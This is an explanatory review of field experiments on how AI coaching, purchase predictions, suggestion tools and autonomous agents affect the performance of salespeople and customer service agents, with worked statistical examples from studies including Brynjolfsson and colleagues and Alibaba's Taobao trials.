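The researchers explain the two ends of the curve by different problems. Bottom-ranked agents suffered most from information overload, because the AI coach gave them more feedback than they could absorb. Top-ranked agents were the most averse to taking advice from software. In an invented example, a manager makes six comments a week and every agent acts on all of them, while the AI coach makes twenty. A middle-ranked agent acts on twelve of the twenty, twice as many as with the manager. A bottom-ranked agent loses track and acts on seven. A top-ranked agent understands all twenty but also acts on seven, because of distrust of the software.

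To test the overload explanation, the researchers limited how much feedback the AI coach gave to 100 other bottom-ranked agents, and their performance improved substantially. This is good evidence for overload, since less feedback should otherwise teach people less.

For the remaining experiment, the researchers recruited 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents. Some had an AI coach, some had a human coach, and some had a manager who passed on the AI coach's feedback. In both groups, combining the AI coach with a manager produced better sales performance than either coach alone, and bottom-ranked agents gained more from the combination than top-ranked ones. Since distrust of software was mainly a problem among top-ranked agents, the combination must have done more than overcome it. The managers may have left out minor points or explained the feedback more clearly.

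An AI coach working alone automates the manager's coaching, while an AI coach paired with a manager automates only the analysis. The pairing takes up managers' time, so it loses some of the cost saving that makes AI coaches attractive. Whether it pays off depends on how much more the agents sell. A company might reasonably use the pairing for its lowest- and highest-ranked agents and the software alone for those in the middle.

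### The same tool can raise or lower sales

Coaching is one of many ways a company can change how its staff use a tool. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, studied several of these ways at once in a field experiment with sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company. The team included Raisch and Krakowski, who had earlier argued that companies need automation and augmentation together.

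One group of salespeople worked as usual, a second received an AI system in its standard form, and a third received the same system, but the company adapted their work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to their "cognitive style". The researchers classified each person as an adaptor or an innovator. In psychology, "adaptor" usually means someone who prefers to improve established ways of working, and "innovator" means someone who prefers to replace them.

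Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* gives the differences from the group that worked as usual:

| Version of the AI system | Meetings with doctors and other decision-makers | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −20% | −20% |
| Tailored | +40% | +16% |

The salespeople with the tailored version of the tool sold 45% more than those with the standard version of the same tool (116 compared with 80). A company that tested only the standard version would have concluded that AI harms sales.

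Meetings rose much more than sales in the tailored group, so its average meeting brought in about 17% less than a meeting held by salespeople without the tool. The extra meetings may have been with less promising customers. Meetings may also take time to produce sales, and the tailored group's sales advantage did grow over time.

Krakowski and colleagues' qualitative evidence suggests that the standard version did harm by creating role conflicts and ambiguity. For example, a salesperson might not know whether to follow the software's plan for the week or their own. *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction*, a summary from Raisch's university, the University of Geneva, also mentions disrupted workflows. Login records show that salespeople in the tailored group used the system more, which explains part of their gain.

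Because the company changed procedures, authority, training and incentives together, the comparison does not show which of them mattered most. Even so, whether sales rose or fell depended on how the company introduced the tool, so it would be a mistake to treat "salespeople with AI" as a single condition.

### A list of likely buyers

In *Augmented Cross-Selling Through Explainable AI*, Haag, Hopf and colleagues (2022) propose helping salespeople by predicting which existing customers will buy another product. They describe this as augmentation because a salesperson still chooses what to offer and conducts the conversation. But they did not give the predictions to any salespeople, so their study can show how good the predictions are but not whether salespeople would sell more with them.

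The data came from a European utility that sells electricity, gas, Internet and cable TV. They covered 220,185 private customers and 547,848 contracts from 2012 to 2017, with details such as the customer's age, electricity consumption, revenue and late payments. The researchers used OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to add 44 variables about each customer's surroundings, including the distance to nearby businesses.

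They then trained models to predict who would make another purchase in the following year. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts customers by a series of simple questions, such as whether the contract is more than five years old. Only about 1% of electricity customers bought an Internet contract in a given year, so a model could be right about 99% of the time by predicting that nobody would. To prevent this, they used a "balanced" random forest, which leaves out most of the non-buyers so that the trees are trained on similar numbers of buyers and non-buyers.

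Haag and colleagues report that their models predict purchases with up to 86% correctness. This figure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. They also describe it, incorrectly, as the probability that a prediction about an individual customer is right.

The results for electricity customers buying Internet contracts in 2017 show the difference. There were 1,884 buyers among 165,553 customers. Recall, the share of actual buyers whom the model flagged, was 0.940. Precision, the share of flagged customers who actually bought, was 0.042. From these numbers,

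$$\text{buyers found} = 0.940 \times 1{,}884 \approx 1{,}770$$

$$\text{customers flagged} = \frac{1{,}770}{0.042} \approx 42{,}000$$

The following table gives the rounded results for all customers.

| | Bought Internet | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,770 | 40,400 | 42,200 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 123,300 | 123,400 |
| All customers | 1,880 | 163,700 | 165,600 |

The model found nearly all the buyers, but about 23 of every 24 customers it flagged did not buy. Its predictions were right for about 76% of customers, while predicting that nobody would buy would have been right for 99%. The model's list is still more useful than that prediction, because flagged customers were almost four times as likely to buy as the average customer.

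A salesperson could also use the list to decide whom not to call. Only about one in 1,100 unflagged customers bought an Internet contract. Someone who picked customers at random would have to call about 156,000 to reach 1,770 buyers, as many as there were among the 42,000 the model flagged. Haag and colleagues suggest that when a customer phones about something else, the salesperson could use the list to decide whether to offer a product or spend the conversation strengthening the customer's loyalty.

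A salesperson could not assume that a flagged customer wants Internet. Calling everyone on the list would take about 3,500 hours at five minutes a call, a year's work for two full-time salespeople. The company would do better to start with the highest-scoring customers, among whom the share of buyers is probably well above 4%.

The list also does not show whose decision a call would change. The model learned from purchases made when no salesperson had seen its predictions, so many of the 1,770 would presumably buy anyway. Calling them would cost money and gain nothing, while calling a less likely buyer might make a sale. To find the customers worth calling, the company would have to call some at random and compare them with similar customers it did not call.

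The researchers' test was also slightly easier than real use. They trained the model on 90% of the customers, including their 2017 purchases, and then predicted what the other 10% bought that year. At the start of 2017, the company would have had only earlier purchases to learn from. The AUC for this product stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 in all five years, so using older data might lower it only a little.

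### What the explanations add

A salesperson who sees only a score does not know what to talk about. Haag and colleagues therefore also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for a customer among the facts behind it:

$$\text{score} = \text{average score} + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \cdots + \phi_n$$

Each φ is the contribution of one fact, such as the customer's age. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. A fact's contribution is the average change in the score from adding that fact, over all the orders in which the facts could be added.

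In an invented example with two facts about a customer, the average score is 0.40. The score rises to 0.60 with only the fact that the customer joined recently, to 0.50 with only the fact that the customer is young, and to 0.80 with both. Joining recently raises the score by 0.20 when it is included first and by 0.30 when it is included after age, so its contribution is the mean of the two, 0.25. By the same calculation, being young contributes 0.15. The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between this customer's score and the average.

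Haag and colleagues illustrated the method with electricity customers who might buy cable TV. The model predicted that people who had been customers longer were less likely to buy. Revenue, age and whether the company had a phone number for the customer also affected the prediction. The researchers concede that most of the influential factors, such as revenue and location, are of little use in a sales conversation.

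They checked that the explanations were similar across ten subsets of the data and then compared buyers with non-buyers in 2017. Eight of the ten most influential facts showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. With about 165,000 customers, though, even a tiny difference can be significant. The difference in having a mobile number on file was significant with an effect size of 0.04, where 0.1 usually counts as small.

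The researchers argue that careful use of these methods can make up for the fact that the explanations are not causal. Their checks do not support this, because a pattern can recur every year without showing what would persuade a customer. Long-standing electricity customers might not have bought the company's TV contract because they dislike change, because they already have one elsewhere or because nobody offered it to them. A salesperson would need to approach each case differently, but SHAP explains only the model's score, not the customer's reason.

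### Purchase predictions in salespeople's hands

*Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analyses an experiment in which an insurance agency in China tested purchase predictions on its salespeople. The experiment ran from August to November 2021 and involved about 11,000 agents. The agency's mobile app already let agents see how consumers responded to their advertising on the social network WeChat. For a randomly chosen group of agents, the app also showed a score for each consumer's intention to buy insurance, with a tag of high, middle or low.

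The software calculated these scores only from responses that every agent could already see, so agents who saw the scores had no extra facts about consumers. Any difference in sales came from having software interpret the responses. Agents still contacted consumers, chose which products to offer and made the sale.

Agents who saw the scores sold 14% more insurance, measured by premiums, and earned 16% more commission than agents who didn't. The software also scored the second group's consumers without showing those agents the scores, so Liu could compare how the two groups treated consumers with similar scores. Agents who saw the scores paid more attention to consumers with high scores and turned more of them into buyers. Much of the gain came from new clients, whom agents knew least about. Long-term policies also made up a larger share of sales.

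The scores were more helpful to agents without a college degree, agents with less than the median experience and agents outside the top quarter for previous sales.

The extra sales came with more adverse selection, in which the people who buy the most cover are also the most likely to claim, so insurers lose money. Agents are supposed to limit this by finding out about a customer's risks as well as selling a policy. Liu measured adverse selection by whether customers with larger policies also made more claims. It increased among agents who had the scores, especially for consumers with high and middle scores.

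Liu attributes the increase in adverse selection to agents putting more effort into selling and less into learning about risk. The scores did not predict claims, so the software was not simply steering agents towards riskier people. The increase was larger where a sale was more profitable, which fits Liu's explanation. It was smaller among agents who sold for only a few insurers and so had more reason to protect those relationships. The 14% gain therefore overstates what the tool was worth to the insurers, though Liu found no sign in policy cancellations that agents had sold customers unsuitable products.

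The insurance experiment makes it more plausible that predictions would help the energy retailer's staff sell more, but it also shows why a company should measure more than sales. A salesperson who concentrates on likely buyers might, for instance, pay less attention to customers who are thinking of leaving.

### Generative AI in sales

Salespeople who receive predictions or coaching still talk to customers themselves, but generative AI can hold the sales conversation in their place. This may be why some recent experiments test it directly on customers instead of giving it to salespeople.

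*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments that added generative AI to different parts of the online shopping process. The share of visitors who bought something rose by 1% to 22%, depending on where the AI was used, while the amount each buyer spent hardly changed. Newer, less active and lower-spending customers responded most. The software dealt with shoppers, so the experiments did not test whether it would help a salesperson sell more.

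In *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, Sun et al. (2025) studied employees at a technology consulting firm rather than salespeople, and gave a random group of them access to a language model to help with their work. Supervisors and outside evaluators both rated this group's work as more creative. The gain was greater for employees with strong metacognitive strategies, such as planning how to approach a problem and checking whether the approach is working. These ratings measure creativity more directly than the telemarketing company's count of unusual questions, and they also point to larger gains for people who already had a relevant skill.

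AI agents can now conduct real sales conversations, although the telemarketing researchers had advised managers to reassure human agents that the bot would only follow scripts. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent that its maker had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to Javo, to an agent using a general-purpose model or to no agent. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of the general-purpose model.

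On 20 websites with staffed live chat, Tannenbaum also compared Javo with the sites' own sales staff. Javo converted 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with it, and the staff converted 11.20%. The difference is too small to show that either was better, but the test ruled out Javo being more than 7% worse. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a human.

Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo and had an interest in the outcome. But the cost difference is large enough that a website owner might choose the software even if it sold somewhat less. The trial did not include staff who used Javo as an assistant, so it does not show whether helping them would have produced more sales than replacing them. It also covered only website chat, where visitors have come to the seller, not calls to people who may have no interest in buying.

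### Who gains, and why the answers differ

| Setting | What the machine did | What the salesperson did | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing | Found interested customers | Answered questions and made the sale | Skilled agents |
| AI coach alone | Analysed calls and gave feedback | Held the sales conversations | Middle-ranked agents, compared with having a human coach |
| AI coach with a manager | Analysed calls; a manager delivered the feedback | Held the sales conversations | Bottom-ranked agents more than top-ranked ones |
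| Pharmaceutical sales | Supported sales work through an AI system | Arranged meetings and sold | Staff whose work arrangements suited their cognitive style |
| Insurance | Scored consumers' intention to buy | Contacted consumers, chose products and sold | Agents with less education, experience or previous sales |

Much of the difference between telemarketing and insurance comes from which part of the job the machine did. The telemarketing bot took over the easiest part and left agents with harder conversations. According to Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise, this should make skill more valuable. The insurance software did a difficult part, estimating from a consumer's clicks how likely that person was to buy. The best agents could presumably do much of this already, so they had less to gain. The suggestions given to support agents help novices in a similar way. In *Generative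 AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, weaker agents also benefited most, while top performers' quality fell.

Some tools also require more of the user than others. An insurance agent can act on a "high" tag without understanding how the software produced it. Feedback from an AI coach helps only if the agent can absorb it and is willing to follow it. Bottom-ranked agents had trouble absorbing it, while top-ranked agents were reluctant to follow it. When the researchers shortened the feedback or had a manager deliver it, bottom-ranked agents gained much more, even though they were no more skilled than before.

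The studies disagree partly because they define weak salespeople differently. Liu's lower-selling group is everyone outside the top quarter, including many agents whom the coaching study would have placed in the middle. The coaching and insurance results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. The telemarketing study compared only a top and a bottom group, so it could not have detected an advantage for people in the middle.

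These differences suggest that if the energy retailer gave its salespeople both the list and the SHAP explanations, the list would probably help new staff most, because experienced staff have already learned to judge whom to approach. The explanations might help experienced staff most, since it takes skill to turn "customer for fourteen years" into something worth saying on the phone.

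## Do customer service workers do better with machine help?

Customer service agents usually work faster when software suggests what to write or shows trainers the agents' weaknesses. Beginners gain the most. It is less clear whether more customers get their problems solved, and some of the best agents do slightly worse work with the help.

The fullest evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of the support tool, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It covers three million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool during the study. Almost nine in ten agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and answered technical questions from small American businesses.

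### How a staggered rollout isolates the effect

The firm introduced the tool mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents with the tool resolved an average of 2.5 issues an hour, while agents who never received it resolved 1.7. This gap overstates the tool's effect, because the agents who received it were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it.

The researchers therefore compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Ana gets the tool in November and Ben does not get it until January. Ana resolves 2.0 issues an hour in October and 2.5 in November, while Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Something other than the tool, perhaps a run of easy questions, presumably helped them both, so the researchers would subtract Ben's improvement from Ana's:

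$$(2.5 - 2.0) - (2.0 - 1.8) = 0.3$$

With thousands of agents, a regression does the same job:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta \, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the output of agent *i* in month *t*. δ accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and α accounts for lasting differences between agents. *X* is the agent's months of experience, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *AI* equals one once the agent has the tool and zero before, so β is the effect of having it.

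The method works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is plausible here because when agents got the tool depended heavily on the availability of training places. Every agent had to attend a three-hour online session before using the tool, and only two people taught them. Managers also avoided sending a whole team at once, since customers would have had to wait. About 5% of the average team had the tool in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021.

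Managers still chose which agents got the tool first, and they might have picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers used the date when the first person on an agent's team got the tool, which the individual agent had less influence over. The estimated effect became larger. They also found effects similar to those in the full study among 22 agents whom the firm had picked at random for a pilot in August 2020. The pilot is a weak check on its own, because the researchers had no information on its control group and had to compare the 22 agents with other colleagues.

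### Fifteen percent more issues an hour

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the tool raised output by 24% when they controlled only for the date and the agent's location. The estimate fell to 15% when they compared each agent's work with that agent's earlier work and allowed for growing experience. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same.

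| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (about 9%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | Almost none |

Shorter chats explain only part of the increase in chats per hour. If chats shrink from 43 minutes to 39.3, an agent can fit in about 9% more of them. The rest of the increase came from agents handling more customers at once. Based on the averages in the table, a typical agent went from about 1.7 simultaneous chats to 1.8.

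Nearly all of the 15% increase came from agents getting through more chats in the same time. The share of problems they solved did not fall and may have risen a little.

### Having the tool and using it

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent sent it or typed something very similar. Output rose by about 10% even among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by nearly 25% among the fifth who followed the most.

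This pattern does not prove that following more suggestions makes an agent more productive. Some agents may follow suggestions closely because the suggestions suit the problems they find hard, and requiring other agents to do the same might achieve little. Sceptical agents did follow more suggestions over the months, which suggests that they came to find them useful.

A randomised experiment at Alibaba can more cleanly separate having a tool from using it. *Generative AI in Action* reports on 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who dealt with returns, refunds and deliveries on Taobao, the company's main shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Of the agents with access, 18% never sent a suggestion and 6% used one in every chat. On an average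 working day, an agent used suggestions in 29% of chats.

The researchers first compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the assistant. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is what a company gets by switching the tool on. They then estimated the effect of use among agents who used the assistant because they had been given access. In its simplest form, the calculation for customer ratings is

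$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{increase in use}} = \frac{0.042}{0.228} \approx 0.18$$

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

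The second column gives the effect of going from never using suggestions to using them in every chat, which few agents did. It also rests on the assumption that the assistant affects only chats in which an agent sends a suggestion. An agent who gets help from the diagnosis but writes their own reply counts as a non-user. If this happened often, the second column overstates the effect of each use. The researchers found no effect on agents who never sent a suggestion, which gives the assumption some support, but those agents may not have read the suggestions either.

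Customers gave better ratings even though they came back just as often with the same problem. The researchers point out that the assistant did not change what agents could offer. If Taobao's rules did not allow a refund, an agent who diagnosed the problem well still could not grant one. But with the assistant, agents replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less and uploaded fewer pictures.

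Access to the assistant, whether or not agents used it, shortened chats by about 9% at the software firm but by only 1% at Alibaba, which had the newer model. The differences between the jobs probably explain more of this gap than the differences between the models. Chats on Alibaba's Taobao lasted less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures, and the assistant mainly helped at the start. The software firm's agents spent much of a 43-minute chat working out what was wrong, so they had more time to save.

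### Beginners and the best agents

Gains at the software firm averaged 15% but varied widely with agents' skill and experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. Output rose by 36% in the bottom fifth and not at all in the top fifth. Less experienced agents also gained more, even among agents of similar skill. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour with the tool, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. The researchers estimated an overall gain of about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents.

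New agents also improved faster with the tool. They started out resolving about 1.8 issues an hour. Those who never had the tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 an hour, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 an hour after five months. A third group, who got the tool in their fifth month, improved slowly until then and afterwards as fast as the agents who had always had it.

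The agents' writing changed too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the similarity between chats by the most and least skilled agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. For comparison, even an individual agent's chats had a similarity of only 0.67 from one month to the next. The weaker agents changed their writing more than the strong ones, which fits the idea that the tool passes on what the best agents do. A shift in the questions customers asked could also have contributed. Agents' English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines.

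The tool helped most with fairly uncommon questions. Half of all chats were about payroll, tax or account access, and these became about 10% shorter. Chats on topics in the 75th to 90th percentile of rarity became 14% shorter, but those on the rarest topics became only 11% shorter. Agents already know how to handle common requests such as password resets, and the model was trained on too few examples of the rarest problems. The published abstract by Brynjolfsson and colleagues describes the gains as largest for "moderately rare" problems.

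For the most skilled agents, the share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the machine's recommendations distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate answer instead of thinking of a better one.

The Alibaba experiment found a larger loss among the top agents. Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. The top fifth still had much higher ratings afterwards, averaging 3.85 compared with 2.98 for the bottom fifth. Even the top agents were fairly new, since agents in the experiment had been in the job for about four months on average.

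Some of this narrowing could be regression to the mean. Agents who land in the bottom group partly because of a few unlucky ratings will tend to improve with or without an assistant, and agents who reach the top group through good luck will tend to fall back. Comparing them with similar agents who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the bottom group's average rating rose by 0.80 points, and the researchers attribute 0.81 points to the assistant. Some of the rise would be expected from luck alone, so the estimates for the two extreme groups are probably too large.

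But other measures, which the researchers had not used to form the groups, also worsened for the top agents. With access to the assistant, the share of their customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. The agents also seem to have paid less attention to each chat. Taobao agents handle between two and three chats at once, and the researchers estimate that using the assistant made top agents spend 27% longer away from a given chat while handling others. They answered 9% more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes.

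Divided attention explains the results better than top agents trusting the software too much, although the estimate of time spent away is imprecise. Top agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the weakest group, and the diagnoses the two groups received matched the final record of the problem about equally often. If divided attention is the cause, limiting how many chats a strong agent takes on may help more than improving the model.

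### What agents kept when the tool failed

An agent who resolves more issues with on-screen suggestions may have learned from them or may only be copying them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could distinguish the two because outages sometimes left agents without suggestions. On September 10, 2020, for example, a software engineer ran a test that crashed the system. The system normally offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, but during this outage the share rose to almost 100%.

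The researchers compared the length of agents' chats during outages of the tool with the length of their chats before they had it. If the agents had only been copying from the tool, their chats should have returned to their old length during outages.

- **When the tool was working,** chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost immediately and stayed that way.
- **During an outage one month after an agent got the tool,** chats were not much shorter than before.
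- **During an outage after three months,** chats were clearly shorter, although the agent had no help at the time.

The benefit during outages thus grew with practice, as one would expect if the agents were learning. Agents who had initially followed many suggestions became much faster even in outages, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement without the tool, even after months of access. The researchers think that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For example, an agent has to try summarising the problem halfway through a chat to find out that customers like it.

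The outage results are better evidence that agents learned than of how much they learned. Outages were rare and may not have happened at random. Chats were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter during outages, an even larger reduction than when the tool was working. This is more likely because the outages happened when chats were shorter anyway, or because the estimates are noisy, than because agents did better without the tool. Agents who followed suggestions closely may also have already been quick learners. And the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem.

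Even so, the results count against the prediction in Althoff and Reichardt's model that easier work teaches people less. At the software firm, managers usually trained agents by going over a few conversations in a weekly meeting. They were often short of time and told agents to cut their handling time without explaining how. The tool showed agents a specific alternative during the conversation.

However, the comparison relies on agents' own work from before they had the tool, so it provides little evidence about agents who have had suggestions since their first day. These agents have never had to find an answer alone and are the most likely to become dependent on the tool, but the study followed them for only about five months.

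### Machine help for the trainer

If much of the benefit comes from training, software might provide it without appearing on the agent's screen. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a large European financial company where 147 agents answered customers' phone calls.

The company's trainers met each agent about every two weeks. They used to pick three calls to discuss, but trainers and agents often felt that these were unrepresentative. From 2023, software analysed all of an agent's calls. It labelled the topics, recorded how long the agent spoke or put the customer on hold, and flagged habits such as filler words. The software used machine learning but not generative AI. Agents had no direct access to the results, and the trainer decided what to pass on. The software thus automated call review and augmented the trainer,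 much as in the case where sales managers delivered an AI coach's feedback.

Two teams started the new training in May and two in July, and a fifth served as a comparison group. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the training shortened calls by about 60 seconds, or 9%. About half of the reduction came from less talking, and most of the rest from less time on hold. The software firm achieved almost the same percentage reduction with live suggestions.

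| Part of the call | Agents with up to four months' experience | More experienced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total handling time | −17% | −7% |
| Speaking | −15% | −9% |
| Customer on hold | −19% | −5% (not significant) |
| Silence | −17% | −6% (not significant) |

Newer agents improved most on the topics they had each found hardest. They put customers on hold less often to ask a colleague or look something up. Experienced agents mostly knew the answers already, but they learned to speak more concisely. The share of their calls with filler words fell by five percentage points, and they used fewer hedges such as "maybe". Unlike the suggestion tools, this kind of help showed no sign of making experienced agents worse.

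Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, though the evidence is weak because customers rated only about 7% of calls. Agents did not take more calls on average, since they could not control how many people phoned, but they had more time for emails and paperwork.

There were only five teams, which limits how far we can rely on the 9% estimate. If a team got simpler procedures in the same month as the software, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of those procedures. The comparison team also included many veterans who had not taken the standard training. Allowing for experience reduced the estimate from 14% to 9%. Reassuringly, Fouarge and colleagues got similar results when they compared the May teams only with the July teams, who worked in a different place and had not yet started.

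### How customers behave and how agents feel

Support agents put up with a lot of abuse, and many leave. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents quit each year, and that each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000. A tool that made the job more bearable could therefore be worth having even if it saved no time.

Customers at the software firm became noticeably friendlier once agents had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score the tone of messages from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The average customer's score rose by 0.18 from a starting point of 0.14. The agents' own tone barely changed, because they were already extremely polite, averaging 0.89. Customers had asked for a supervisor in about 6% of chats, and that rate fell by nearly 25%.

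Among agents with less than six months' experience, the tool was associated with a 40% fall in departures. The evidence for this is weaker than for output, because an agent can leave only once, so the same agent's departures cannot be compared with and without the tool. The firm may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

Agents' moods may be harder to improve than customers' politeness. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied an American company that delivers prepared meals. The company gave its chat agents a tool that suggested replies, starting each agent on a randomly chosen date between January and September 2021. At the end of each day, agents rated their mood on a seven-point scale from "Very Unhappy" to "Very Happy".

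Agents with the tool reported worse moods on average, but the effect varied with the channels they worked in. Agents who worked only in chat felt better once they had the tool. Those who also answered phone calls or emails felt better on their chat days but worse on other days, when they had to work without it. The researchers think the tool raised these agents' expectations, and their interviews with agents support this. But the company randomised only the starting dates, not who worked in which channel, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they disliked the phone.

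The tool also made agents less likely to report a negative mood, but it made them less likely to be "Very Happy" rather than moderately happy. In interviews, agents described solving a customer's problem as rewarding in itself, so they may feel less pride, as well as less stress, when the software comes up with the solution and they click on it.

New agents gained the most here as well. Zhang and Narayandas estimate that without the tool, the average agent needed more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a complete beginner who had it. This fits the lower turnover among new chat agents at the software firm.

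The same two researchers ran another randomised experiment with suggested replies in online chats. The Alibaba researchers say the suggestions improved both response speed and customers' tone. According to a summary from Harvard, such help is most valuable in certain kinds of conversation, such as when a company is trying to keep a customer.

### When the machine talks to the customer first

An upset customer is harder to win back if software caused the annoyance. In August 2024 Alibaba tested a more autonomous system on Taobao, which answered some standard questions while a human worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the system, which could take on less than 10% of chats. The workers handled the rest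 as before.

This is partial automation, because the worker took over only when the software raised an alarm or when they chose to step in. The chats that the system could take on became shorter. Customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, but they rated these chats substantially lower.

Workers kept up the quality of service when the software handed over a problem that was too difficult for it. They did less well when it handed over a customer who was already angry, sending fewer messages and looking less actively for a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer's mood had worsened, kept up more effort.

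The comparison does not prove that earlier intervention would improve the outcome of the angry chats, because the timing was not random. Workers may have stepped in early where they could see an easy solution. Earlier intervention could still plausibly help, because under supervised automation the customer reads the software's mistake before the supervisor steps in. Suggested replies avoid this problem because the agent can discard a bad suggestion without the customer seeing it.

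Service improved in the workers' other chats, which were not open to the software. Workers switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the software was handling part of their load. Their pay also gave them a reason to focus on these chats, because Alibaba adjusted pay for them according to quality but paid for the chats open to the software by volume. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality hardly changed. A company that looked only at this total would miss the unhappy customers in the chats open to the software and the better service in the others.

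### Who is paid for what the best agents know

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their results to other jobs or tools. They studied one firm, one occupation and one tool, which used a GPT model that predates ChatGPT. The firm's products were also fairly stable. If products change quickly, a model trained on old conversations may recommend outdated solutions. The Alibaba and meal-delivery experiments show that some findings hold elsewhere, particularly the large gains for beginners. But none of these studies measures changes in hiring or in total demand for agents.

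These results also do not show whether agents earned more. Managers at the software firm estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and thought the tool might have raised those bonuses. But they said that firms commonly make targets harder when too many agents reach them. Agents could then resolve 15% more issues for the same pay.

The best agents could end up worse off. Much of the skill that the tool passes on came from their conversations, but their own output did not rise. If the firm raises its targets because the tool has helped beginners catch up, the top agents may lose part of their bonus.

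Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that if top agents stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from. Like other agents, top agents followed more suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The researchers saw no sign yet that later versions were less helpful. Agents who started with a more recent version gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

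The problem could still arise if, for example, a software update causes a new fault and a skilled agent spends an extra 20 minutes finding the cause. The model might learn the solution and save ten minutes in each of the next 300 chats about the fault, or 50 hours in total. But the extra 20 minutes would worsen the agent's own figures for that day, so a bonus for speed would penalize the agent for finding the solution.

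The researchers suggest that firms may need to reward agents for what they contribute to training, but they do not propose a scheme. An employer could reply that wages already pay for these conversations. That reply addresses fairness better than incentives, because agents agreed to those wages for helping customers, and nothing in their pay encourages them to find solutions that others can reuse.

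Paying agents for each contribution would be difficult, because a model blends thousands of conversations and nobody can easily trace a suggestion back to one agent. It would be simpler to make improving the suggestions a separate task and pay agents for the hours they spend on it. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask highly skilled agents to review the software's suggestions and write better ones. This would not compensate agents for the past conversations that have already trained the model.

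## Which does best on the same task: the machine, the worker or the two together?

A company choosing between augmentation and automation needs to know how the worker alone, the machine alone and the two together perform on the same task. The support tool raised agents' output by 15% compared with working without it. The firm never tried letting the software answer customers alone, so the result doesn't show whether helping the agents was better than replacing them.

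Suppose the accounting-software company takes 100 refund requests for which it already knows the right decision, and tries all three.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 |
| Agent with the software's recommendation | 12 |
| Software alone | 8 |

An experiment that covered only the first two rows would show that the software cut agents' errors by 40%, and the company might well give every agent the tool. But the software alone would have cut errors by 60%. The agents corrected 4 of its 8 mistakes but overruled 8 of its 92 correct decisions, leaving 12 errors.

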